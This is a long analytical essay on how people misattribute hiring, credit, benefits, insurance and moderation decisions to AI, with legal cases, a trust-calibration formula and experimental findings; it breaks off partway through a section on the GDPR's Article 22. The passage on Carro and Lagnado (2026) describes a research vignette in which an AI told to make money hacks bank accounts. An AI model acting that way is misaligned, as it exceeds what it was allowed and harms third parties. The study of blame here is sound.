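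Workday told the court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. But it also described a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which uses AI to compare an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin rejected Workday's narrow view of what Mobley's claim covered. Mobley's theory was that the software took part in the decision, which she called broader than automatic rejection. An applicant with a "low" score might be covered even if a recruiter made the rejection. Lin did not find that the feature had discriminated against anyone, since the plaintiffs only had to make plausible allegations at that stage.

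The case against Workday has since grown. In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants (HR Dive, 2026). In June, a judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). By September, the plaintiffs were also seeking to sue as a class (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday replied with two filings on 10 November (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

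According to Workday, 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on at least one of the three disputed features, and nearly 500 had not. If that is right, more than four in five of the employers that rejected or ignored these applicants were not using the AI they blame. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how often job applicants wrongly blame AI, but it is one side's argument in a lawsuit. It also counts employers rather than applications, so if most of the applications went to the 112, Workday's AI could have been involved in most of the rejections. And an employer without these features may still have bought AI from another company.

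Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is a good reason not to treat a rejection as a sign of AI, but it is weak evidence that the AI made no difference, because people join a lawsuit like this after a string of rejections. If they mainly list employers that turned them down, the two groups will look alike however biased the software is. Testing whether the AI made a difference would require comparing how often older and younger applicants succeed at employers with and without each feature. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the company's data did not include it. The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

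A model can also assess applicants without their knowledge. HR Dive mentions a separate case against Eightfold AI, which allegedly used AI to rank people by their "likelihood of success" without telling them. An applicant who didn't know about the ranking might blame the recruiter for a rejection, or might not blame anyone.

### The Meta dismissals

The same dispute has now arisen over dismissals. In July 2026, 26 of the roughly 8,000 employees Meta had selected for redundancy, a tenth of its workforce, sued the company, saying that AI had picked them. According to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), the lawsuit lists internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, algorithm-assisted performance rankings, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI tools. All 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received an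 adjustment for a disability. They argue that someone on maternity leave cannot build up such scores. Meta answered that workforce decisions "were and are made by people, not AI."

Both accounts could be true. When a manager picks ten names from a list ranked by software, the manager has made a decision, and in a sense so has the software. Several items on the plaintiffs' list may not be AI. A dashboard that counts how often an employee uses a chatbot measures AI use with ordinary arithmetic. According to Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, one plaintiff says her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated her absence as a gap. If so, the fault is in how somebody defined the score, and a manager with a spreadsheet could have made the same mistake.

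The public may never find out which version is right. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that Meta's employment contracts send the merits of the dispute to individual, confidential arbitration. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to temporarily halt the dismissals, although he said the case raised "serious questions".

### Apple Card

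Official investigators can find out more than job-seekers or litigants because they can demand the files. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, even though they filed joint tax returns. He called the algorithm sexist. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

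Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, used a statistical model and a written lending policy. It assessed each spouse individually, on factors such as income, debts and payment history.

The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its March 2021 report found no unlawful discrimination against women, and the department could use the applicants' credit records to explain the decisions that people had complained about. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. But a wife who has only ever been an authorised user of her husband's cards may have a much thinner credit history than his. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

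The couples were right that software had set their limits, but apparently wrong about why. A loan officer following the same policy would also have treated the spouses differently. That doesn't make the policy fair. If couples have traditionally put accounts in the husband's name, judging each spouse on individual history will tend to favour men, whether a model or a person does it.

### England's 2020 exam grades

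In August 2020 students demonstrated in London against "the algorithm" that had lowered their A-level results, the grades that decide university places in England. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, its formula did not use the predictions. It took the school's results in the subject from recent years, adjusted them for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If a teacher predicted five A grades in a class of 20 but the school's record implied that 10% would get an A, the top two pupils got one and the other three moved down, however good they were. In very small classes the teachers' predictions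 did count, which helped private schools because they have more classes of that size.

The formula drew on past data, but people wrote its steps and Ofqual published them, so it was much closer to a fixed rule than to a learned model. Almost 40% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Four days after the results, the government backed down and let pupils take their teachers' grade if it was higher.

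The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, reviewed the episode in March 2021 and found that the exam regulators had not fully communicated the limits and uncertainty of their models. But the central constraint came from ministers, who had told Ofqual to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers' predictions would have raised the share of top grades from about a quarter to well over a third. Any method that followed the ministers' instruction, even grading by a committee of headteachers, would have had to lower many predicted grades, and a better formula could only have changed which pupils received lower ones.

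### Robodebt

In 2016, Australians who had claimed benefits began receiving demands for debts that many of them did not owe. They and the press called the scheme "Robodebt", and commentators abroad have often listed it among AI failures.

The government's software used a fixed rule, not a learned model. It compared the income people had reported for each fortnight with the yearly figure held by the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not produce old payslips, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and then truthfully report no income while on benefits. Her yearly income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and the government would ask for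 money back.

Staff had used income averaging before, but with more checking. The new scheme removed most of the checks and left recipients to disprove the debt. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but officials went ahead. The nickname was partly accurate because software issued debts that no human had properly examined. But the errors in the amounts came from a simple averaging formula that people had chosen.

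### Cigna and nH Predict

Stories about American health insurers often treat two different systems as one. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. Patients sued, and the case became a standard example of AI denying care.

Cigna's software, PxDx, compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses the company will pay for. If they don't match, it puts the claim in a batch for a doctor to sign. Cigna called this simple sorting technology and denied that it used AI, which fits ProPublica's description of a fixed rule. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna also pointed out that the patients had already been treated. Although a doctor formally made every decision, the complaint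 that no doctor had considered the case was still fair.

The algorithm nH Predict fits the label "AI" better. It belongs to a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, and estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued, saying that the company used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing care and overrode the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide to what care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, which, if accurate, left case managers very little to decide.

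The plaintiffs' best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from appeals, where the company or a judge reversed about nine in ten of the refusals that patients challenged. But the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would be two appeals and roughly two reversals. Those two cases can't show how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong, especially since people probably appeal when their case is strong.

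No official inquiry has settled the matter, and a court allowed part of the lawsuit to go ahead in February 2025. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined UnitedHealth's records and reported in October 2024 that its insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but the subcommittee did not establish that nH Predict caused it. Several states have since passed laws on AI in insurance.

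### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People in the Netherlands were right to suspect a machine-learning model. For years the tax authority wrongly accused parents of defrauding the childcare benefit system and made them repay tens of thousands of euros each. Many of them had a migrant background and believed the authority had singled them out. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

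From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, but according to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, they were not told why a score was high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

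The model selected people for checking, but it did not set the penalty. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authority had followed an all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who could not document a small part of her childcare costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. The courts upheld this reading until 2019. In one notorious operation, the suspicion came from officials, who thought a childminding agency was committing fraud and stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used it. A parent who blamed a discriminatory algorithm for her €30,000 debt may therefore have been right that it led an official to open her file, but the debt itself came from how the authority read the law.

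### Matching the remedy to the cause

The diagnosis matters because each fault calls for a different repair, and the wrong one can leave the injury exactly as it was.

| Fault | What would help | What would leave the fault in place |
|---|---|---|
| A bad rule, such as Robodebt's averaging or a six-month limit on career gaps | Changing or repealing the rule | A more accurate model, or a human who must apply the same rule |
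| A bad model, as the Dutch risk model was and Workday's may be | Testing its results for different groups, removing unlawful inputs, and comparing its predictions with what happened | A signature from an official who cannot see the reasons for a score |
| Staff without time, as at Cigna and in many recruitment offices | Fewer cases for each person, and the authority to disagree with the software | A ban on AI |
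| A decision that nobody explains, as with Apple Card | Specific reasons, and a chance to correct the record | A test for bias that the lender passes |

Some cases need more than one fix. If the Dutch authority had only removed nationality from its model, officials would have ruined a different set of parents. If it had only changed the repayment rule, the model would still have flagged foreign citizens for investigation, although a missing receipt would have cost those families far less.

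Extra staff time helps more often than any other remedy that leaves the cause in place. With an hour for each file, a Robodebt officer could have phoned an employer to find out when the person had worked. But Ofqual officials would still have had to keep national results in line with the previous year's, even if they had spent an hour on each pupil.

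## How the believed decision-maker changes trust

A job applicant may believe that AI makes most of an employer's hiring decisions and that AI is bad at judging people. She could be wrong about either, and either mistake would affect how much she trusts the employer. Trust calibration, the match between how reliable a person thinks a decision process is and how reliable it actually is, therefore depends on beliefs about both who decides and how well each kind of decision-maker does the job.

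### A formula for misplaced trust

For each decision source, let *q* be the share of decisions it really makes and *p* the share a person believes it makes. Let *r* be its true reliability, meaning the proportion of its decisions that are correct, and *b* the reliability the person believes it has. Her trust in the whole process is the sum of *p* × *b* over all the sources, while the trust that the process deserves is the sum of *q* × *r*. The difference splits into two parts:

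Σ(*p*·*b*) − Σ(*q*·*r*) = Σ((*p* − *q*)·*b*) + Σ(*q*·(*b* − *r*))

The first part on the right comes from misattribution and the second from misjudged reliability. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| True share of decisions (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Believed share (*p*) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True reliability (*r*) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Believed reliability (*b*) | 0.60 | 0.85 |

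The applicant's trust is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.65. The process's actual reliability is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.83, so her trust is 0.18 too low. Her mistake about who or what decides accounts for 0.125 of the gap (0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.85 = −0.125), and her mistakes about how reliable each decision-maker is account for the other 0.055 (0.3 × −0.30 + 0.7 × 0.05 = −0.055).

With only two sources, the misattribution part is the error in AI's share multiplied by the difference in believed reliability, here 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.85). If the applicant thought AI and recruiters were equally reliable, this part would be zero, and she would trust the employer as much as if she knew who decided, even if her belief about that were completely wrong.

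The size of each part also depends on which mistake the employer corrects first. If it tells her the true shares and she keeps her opinions of AI and recruiters, her trust rises by 0.125 to 0.775. If it instead convinces her of the true reliabilities while she still thinks AI makes 80% of the decisions, her trust rises to 0.88. That is more than is warranted, because she overestimates how much the employer uses AI, which in this example is more accurate than the recruiters.

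The formula can include a fixed rule as a third source, or a recruiter working from a model's score as a fourth. Filling in the formula with real data is harder, because researchers seldom measure trust as believed reliability. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many defined trust incompletely or not at all. Experiments can still show whether people treat the same decision differently when they think AI made it.

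### Moderation decisions with different labels

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each. The researchers used nine real posts, chosen mainly because people in an earlier survey disagreed about whether they should be removed. They randomly assigned whether Facebook had supposedly removed a post or left it up, and also varied who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

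After each decision, respondents answered five questions about their satisfaction with it, their trust in the process, its fairness, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The answers added up to a perceived legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.78 points lower than contractors, but the standard error was 0.60, so the true difference could plausibly range from about two points in the contractors' favour to slightly in the algorithms' favour.

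Large platforms rely on contractors and algorithms far more than on expert panels, so a user whose post has disappeared usually wants to know which of those two removed it. The experiment was too small to distinguish a modest difference between the two from no difference.

Agreement with the outcome mattered more than any of the labels. Participants who agreed most strongly gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who disagreed most strongly. But one step on the five-point agreement scale made a difference of about 1.9 points, roughly as much as replacing an algorithm with experts. Pan and colleagues found no sign that the labels mattered more to people who disliked the outcome. The participants were judging other people's posts, but if the same holds for people whose own posts are removed, telling them who decided would recover only a little of the lost legitimacy.

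When participants compared the four processes, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% called it the least trustworthy, slightly more than the 30% who called it the most trustworthy. Almost a third worried about how well algorithms perform, while only 2% had that worry about contractors, whom people more often suspected of following their own agenda or Facebook's. A user who changes her mind about who removed her post may therefore trust the platform as little as before, but for a different reason.

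*Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic experiment, in which the stated moderator mattered only when the moderated comment was ambiguous. Nearly 400 people tried out what they thought was a new social network for sharing pictures of food and were asked to log in at least twice a day for two days. Bots played the other users, and one bot posted a comment to another that was clearly harassment for half of the groups and ambiguous for the other half. Some participants read that AI had moderated the comment, others read that fellow users had, and the rest saw no source.

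Participants trusted all three kinds of moderation about equally when the comment was clear, according to Newswise's account of the study. When it was ambiguous, they had more doubts about AI's decision and about whether the system was accountable. So how reliable people think AI is can depend on the case, and someone may trust it to recognise a threat but not a joke. The disputes that reach the press tend to involve context, where believing that AI made the decision seems to reduce trust the most. The human moderators in this experiment were other users, though, and people might react differently to paid staff.

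Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, assigned 676 people to 18 conditions that varied the source of a moderation decision (AI, a human or both), its transparency (three levels) and the decision itself (to flag a post or leave it alone). The posts contained hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On the whole, participants trusted AI as much as humans, but those who thought of AI as accurate and objective trusted it more, and those who thought of a machine's inability to make subjective judgements trusted it less.

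The average difference in trust can therefore be close to zero even if some people would lose trust on hearing that AI made the decision, because others would gain it. According to Penn State, the same research found that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation. Molina and Sundar suggest that this may come from distrust of social media companies and the mainstream media. A conservative user who wrongly attributes a contractor's decision to AI may trust the platform more as a result.

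In one version of the experiment, participants could add their own terms to a list of words the AI had selected to classify posts. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that those who did so trusted the AI as much as a human editor. Each of the 18 conditions had about 38 people, so findings about particular combinations are less certain than the overall comparison between AI and humans, which uses about 225 people for each source.

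### A human label on a bad argument

The largest effect of a label comes from an experiment about arguments instead of decisions. For *Label Over Logic?*, 505 Americans each rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy such as a slippery slope. Everyone read comments from the same pool, all of which people had written with AI assistance, but the stated author varied. These are the average ratings for the comments with fallacies, on a five-point scale where a higher number means better logic:

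| Stated author | Rating of faulty comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None given | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings whatever the label. The difference for faulty comments remained when the researchers looked only at people who remembered their label correctly.

Comments without a label scored about as low as comments labelled AI. So the human label made people more lenient toward bad reasoning, while the AI label did little to lower their opinion of it. Participants who saw one of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which suggests they read less critically. They were just as confident in their ratings.

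Decisions might work the same way. If a rejection email has a recruiter's name on it, an applicant might accept a poor reason that she would question in an unsigned email. Mistaking AI for a human would then do more harm than the reverse, because she wouldn't make a complaint she ought to make. Nobody has shown this with decisions, and the participants here had nothing at stake in the arguments they judged.

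### Aversion and appreciation across many studies

Researchers call a preference for humans over software algorithm aversion, and the opposite preference algorithm appreciation. MIT's *How we really judge AI* traces the debate to an influential 2015 paper, which found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. Later studies found both preferences, and in 2025 researchers tried to explain why in two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies.

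Both use Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Negative values mean that people preferred the human. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average of −0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a better rating than one judging AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

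Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that people prefer AI only if they consider it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of them as individuals. Across 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27) and preferred humans by a larger margin when either failed (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who want a human doctor to check them for skin cancer even when AI is more accurate, because they feel that a doctor will consider their particular circumstances.

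This explanation suggests that a mistaken belief about who or what made a decision will do more damage in some fields than in others. Few people want a spam filter to understand them, but an applicant explaining a career gap wants an employer to understand her. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes an American experiment from 2018 in which people considered algorithms less fair than humans for hiring and evaluating work, partly because they found being assessed by a machine dehumanising.

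The averages are a poor guide to any one kind of decision. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a range that should contain the results of about four in five new studies. Even where people generally prefer AI, that range runs from −0.14 to 0.67, excluding a few extreme results, so a new study could easily find a mild preference for humans.

The evidence is also dated. The supplement lists no papers published after 2022, so most participants had probably never talked to a modern chatbot. Zehnle and colleagues found that resistance to AI had weakened over time and almost disappeared in the most recent years, particularly when people judged performance or competence. They also found less resistance in more realistic studies. Both findings suggest that wrongly blaming AI now reduces trust less than the older laboratory experiments indicated.

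The two meta-analyses have conflicting findings about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than invisible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots. The conflict hardly matters for content moderation or benefits, but it shows how much an average depends on which studies the researchers include and how they sort them.

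### The illusion of understanding people

People may trust human decision-makers more because they think they understand them. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi and colleagues, 2022) tested this for judges, recruiters and radiologists. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) reports that participants in the first experiments said they understood a human's decision process better than an algorithm's. When asked to explain the process, they claimed less understanding of both, and the drop was larger for humans. In some cases the difference disappeared.

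Bonezzi and colleagues propose that projection explains this. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the expert does much the same, but they do not assume this about software. Two experiments with 400 people each tested the idea.

In the first, some participants read that even ordinary people are good at predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, while others read that ordinary people are very bad at it. This claim about people like themselves changed how well they thought they understood a judge's method. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated their understanding at 4.64 and the second at 3.76. Ratings for an algorithm were almost the same in both groups (3.96 and 3.99). After trying to explain the method step by step, all the groups rated their understanding at between 3.1 and 3.3.

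In the second experiment, some participants wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. Their claimed understanding of the radiologist dropped from 4.17 to 3.25, level with the ratings for the algorithm, which again barely changed. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* found a similar illusion about doctors in a separate set of preregistered experiments.

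A further experiment connected understanding to trust. Bonezzi and colleagues asked 300 people to imagine that they had recorded a video interview for a job and failed the screening:

| Who reviewed the video | Understanding (1–7) | Trust in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| A recruiter, after writing about how they differed from one | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| An algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

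Trust in the algorithm was almost 1.2 points lower than trust in the recruiter. The researchers estimated that the difference in understanding accounted for about 0.44 of those points, so most of the gap had other causes. The middle row is better evidence for their theory than this estimate, because thinking about how they differed from a recruiter lowered people's trust in the recruiter's decision by 0.4 points, although they had learned nothing new about how recruiters work.

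An applicant who wrongly blames AI may therefore trust her rejection less than she would if she knew a recruiter had made the decision. But part of her trust in the recruiter would rest on the illusion that she understands how recruiters judge videos. If she found out that a recruiter had rejected her, and also realised how little she understood, her trust might not recover much.

The illusion may also affect how much explanation people ask for. In three other experiments with about 200 people each, participants rated how much the decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed it. They wanted more explanation from the algorithm each time, and the difference was largest in hiring (5.66 for the algorithm and 4.73 for the recruiter, on a seven-point scale). Both ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so an applicant would probably want an explanation from the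 recruiter too.

### From one failure to other systems

People also misjudge AI's reliability because they expect the same tasks to be difficult for AI as for humans, according to a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). When AI fails at something easy for a human, they conclude too quickly that it is bad in general, and when it succeeds at something difficult for a human, they are too impressed. Discord's software may still be very good at recognising most of the images it is meant to catch, even though it mistook a chessboard for prohibited material. It is natural to conclude from that mistake that the software is useless, because no human would make it.

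People can also apply the lesson to systems that had nothing to do with the mistake. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) compared reactions to failures by algorithms and by people in government, using 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. One study used a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had calculated the new hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

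The average on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The researchers found differences of about half a point in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a later study, people who scored better on a test of AI knowledge generalised as much as those who scored worse.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all alike. Participants rated algorithms in such jobs as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the effect. The researchers then told some participants that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. Expected failure for the second algorithm dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person. The test is a little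 heavy-handed because it more or less tells participants not to generalise, but it shows that people will treat algorithms as separate if they have a reason to.

Expecting similar systems to fail in similar ways is sometimes reasonable. Two states may buy software from the same company, and agencies that build on the same language model may share some of its faults. Longoni and colleagues considered shared faults unlikely in the systems they had in mind, because agencies used different suppliers or developed their own. The word "algorithm", used throughout the experiments, can also mean either a fixed rule or a learned model. Someone who hears about a failed rule and then expects an unrelated learned model to fail is generalising much further than the evidence allows.

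Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for disability benefits from their own state if it used an algorithm, and the same was true of cash support for families and consumer protection services. After a story about a county police department's failure to prevent child abuse, trust in another police force was 2.52 on a seven-point scale if both forces used an algorithm and 4.02 if both relied on a person.

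This is how one misattribution can become expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a story about an AI failure lowers a reader's belief in the reliability of AI at other agencies by 0.06, while a story about a human failure lowers her belief in the reliability of other officials by 0.02. An official makes a serious mistake, and the press blames AI. The cost to the reader's trust in each unrelated agency depends on how much she thinks that agency uses AI:

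| What she believes about other agencies | Trust lost if she blames the official | Trust lost if she blames AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes 80% of decisions | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048 |
| AI makes 30% of decisions | 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 | 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 |

If a person thinks AI is everywhere, blaming it for a decision lowers her trust in each agency 12 times as much as blaming an official does. If she thinks AI makes 30% of decisions, wrongly blaming it makes little difference. Most of the lost trust therefore comes from wrongly blaming AI in one case while also overestimating how much other agencies use it.

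People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a careless official when an AI system fails. They lose less trust as a result, but they may not ask whether other agencies use the same system, and they may continue to trust software that deserves suspicion.

In another study by Longoni and colleagues, the effect disappeared when an algorithm assisted a person who made the final decision. After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, participants rated the likelihood of wrong calculations in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm would make the final decision, but 4.30 if it would assist a person who did. The second rating was slightly below the 4.60 given to a person after another person's failure. Agencies can therefore gain trust by announcing that a human has the final say. Whether they deserve that trust depends on what the human does, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim,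 as Cigna's did, adds little reliability.

### Null results and guesses about the source

In these experiments, Ozanne and colleagues found no effect of the stated source when harassment was clear, Molina and Sundar found none on average, and Pan and colleagues found none when comparing algorithms with contractors. The source sometimes makes no difference to behaviour either. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research showing that explanations for removed posts helped guide users' behaviour whether a bot or a human wrote the explanation. In *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*, Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues found that people were less likely to report a second harassing comment if they could see who had moderated the first. Whether the moderator was AI or other users affected reporting only indirectly, through what participants took to be normal on the site.

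The experiments support a modest version of the claim that people's trust in a decision depends on who or what they believe made it. The effect is clearest for hiring, failures in government and cases that need judgement, but it is small or absent for obvious rule-breaking. Blame and outrage may follow a different pattern.

Experimenters also tell participants who made the decision, and most accept it, but an applicant in ordinary life is rarely that sure. If misattribution raises her estimate of AI's share from 30% to 80%, the formula implies half the effect of a switch from a definite human to a definite AI. In the video-interview experiment, that would be about 0.6 points out of seven instead of 1.2.

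An applicant's distrust may also influence her guess about whether AI made the decision. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people more often credited humans with the pictures they liked, so applicants who resent a decision may be readier to suspect AI. A survey would then find that people who blame AI trust employers less, even if blaming AI had not affected their trust. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the source at random, but this means they cannot measure how people behave when they work out the source for themselves.

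When participants aren't told the source, their responses give some idea of what they assume, but results differ between studies. In the study by Ozanne and colleagues, people treated an unknown moderator of ambiguous comments more like a human than like AI. In *Label Over Logic?*, participants judged unlabelled comments much as they judged those attributed to AI, though perhaps only because nothing had encouraged them to be lenient.

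In one study by Longoni and colleagues, some participants read that an organisation had calculated unemployment benefits wrongly, but not whether a person or an algorithm was responsible. Asked who had decided, on a scale from 1 (algorithms) to 7 (people), they answered 5.97 on average, so they mostly assumed that people had made the mistake. Participants who knew an algorithm was responsible expected other algorithms to fail more often than this group expected other organisations to fail. These results are evidence against a general habit of blaming AI, at least in the early 2020s and among people given no clues about who decided.

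Someone who infers from a one-minute rejection that AI made the decision also has reason to be unhappy with the quick rejection itself. When YouTube told creators that staff had reviewed their appeals, those who believed it had reason to think less of the staff. The formula shows how correcting a belief about who decides can therefore lower trust. Suppose the applicant in the first example learns that recruiters actually make 70% of the decisions, but concludes from her own treatment that they are no better than AI and lowers her rating of them from 0.85 to 0.60. Her belief about who decides is now correct, but her trust has fallen from 0.65 to 0.60, further below the 0.83 that the process deserves.

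## Complaints, appeals and notices that say who decided

People tend to trust an algorithm's hiring decisions less than a recruiter's, but they are less outraged when the algorithm discriminates. Bigman and colleagues found this in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), a set of eight studies in which people read about gender discrimination in hiring. Participants who thought an algorithm had discriminated also held the company less responsible and were less likely to consider it legally liable. The researchers attributed these milder reactions to motive, because people readily see a sexist recruiter as prejudiced but seldom see an algorithm that way. The company also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did.

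A newer experiment seems to contradict this. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had 50 people read a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2) and more to blame (78.4 against 45).

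The two findings are compatible because the researchers compared different things. Bigman and colleagues had people judge a company, and varied whether its algorithm or its employee had discriminated. Carro and Lagnado had each person judge two agents in the same story, a user who made a harmless request and an AI that chose to commit a crime, so it is unsurprising that people judged the user more favorably. Their participants also did not rate how angry they were with a company. A person can believe that AI caused an injustice and still be less angry about it than if a bigoted manager had caused it.

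Carro and Lagnado's later experiments fit this explanation. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user as the greater cause (82 against 62.2) and blamed him far more (86.7 against 47.4). The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. People consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the two had done the same thing. This is the closest match to Bigman and colleagues' comparison, and the result is in the same direction. The research that Carro and Lagnado review from other fields is mixed, with people blaming self-driving systems more than the humans involved but judging humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

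Wrongly blaming AI could therefore protect an employer from deserved anger. Suppose a manager rejects a woman because he expects her to have children soon, and she assumes that software made the decision. She may trust the company less but also be less likely to accuse it of sexism. If she does complain, she may ask for an audit of software that played no part in the decision. However, the participants in these studies were bystanders, and someone who has just lost a job offer may be furious whether a person or software was responsible.

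### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In the EU, one of the most important rights for challenging a decision depends on how the organisation made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can at least obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

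As with the UK's test, an applicant who blames AI for a decision made by a fixed rule loses little by the mistake, but she has a bigger problem if a person took part, because the decision may then not count as solely automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reduced that problem in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to list the factors or their weights, calling them a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided who got a loan.

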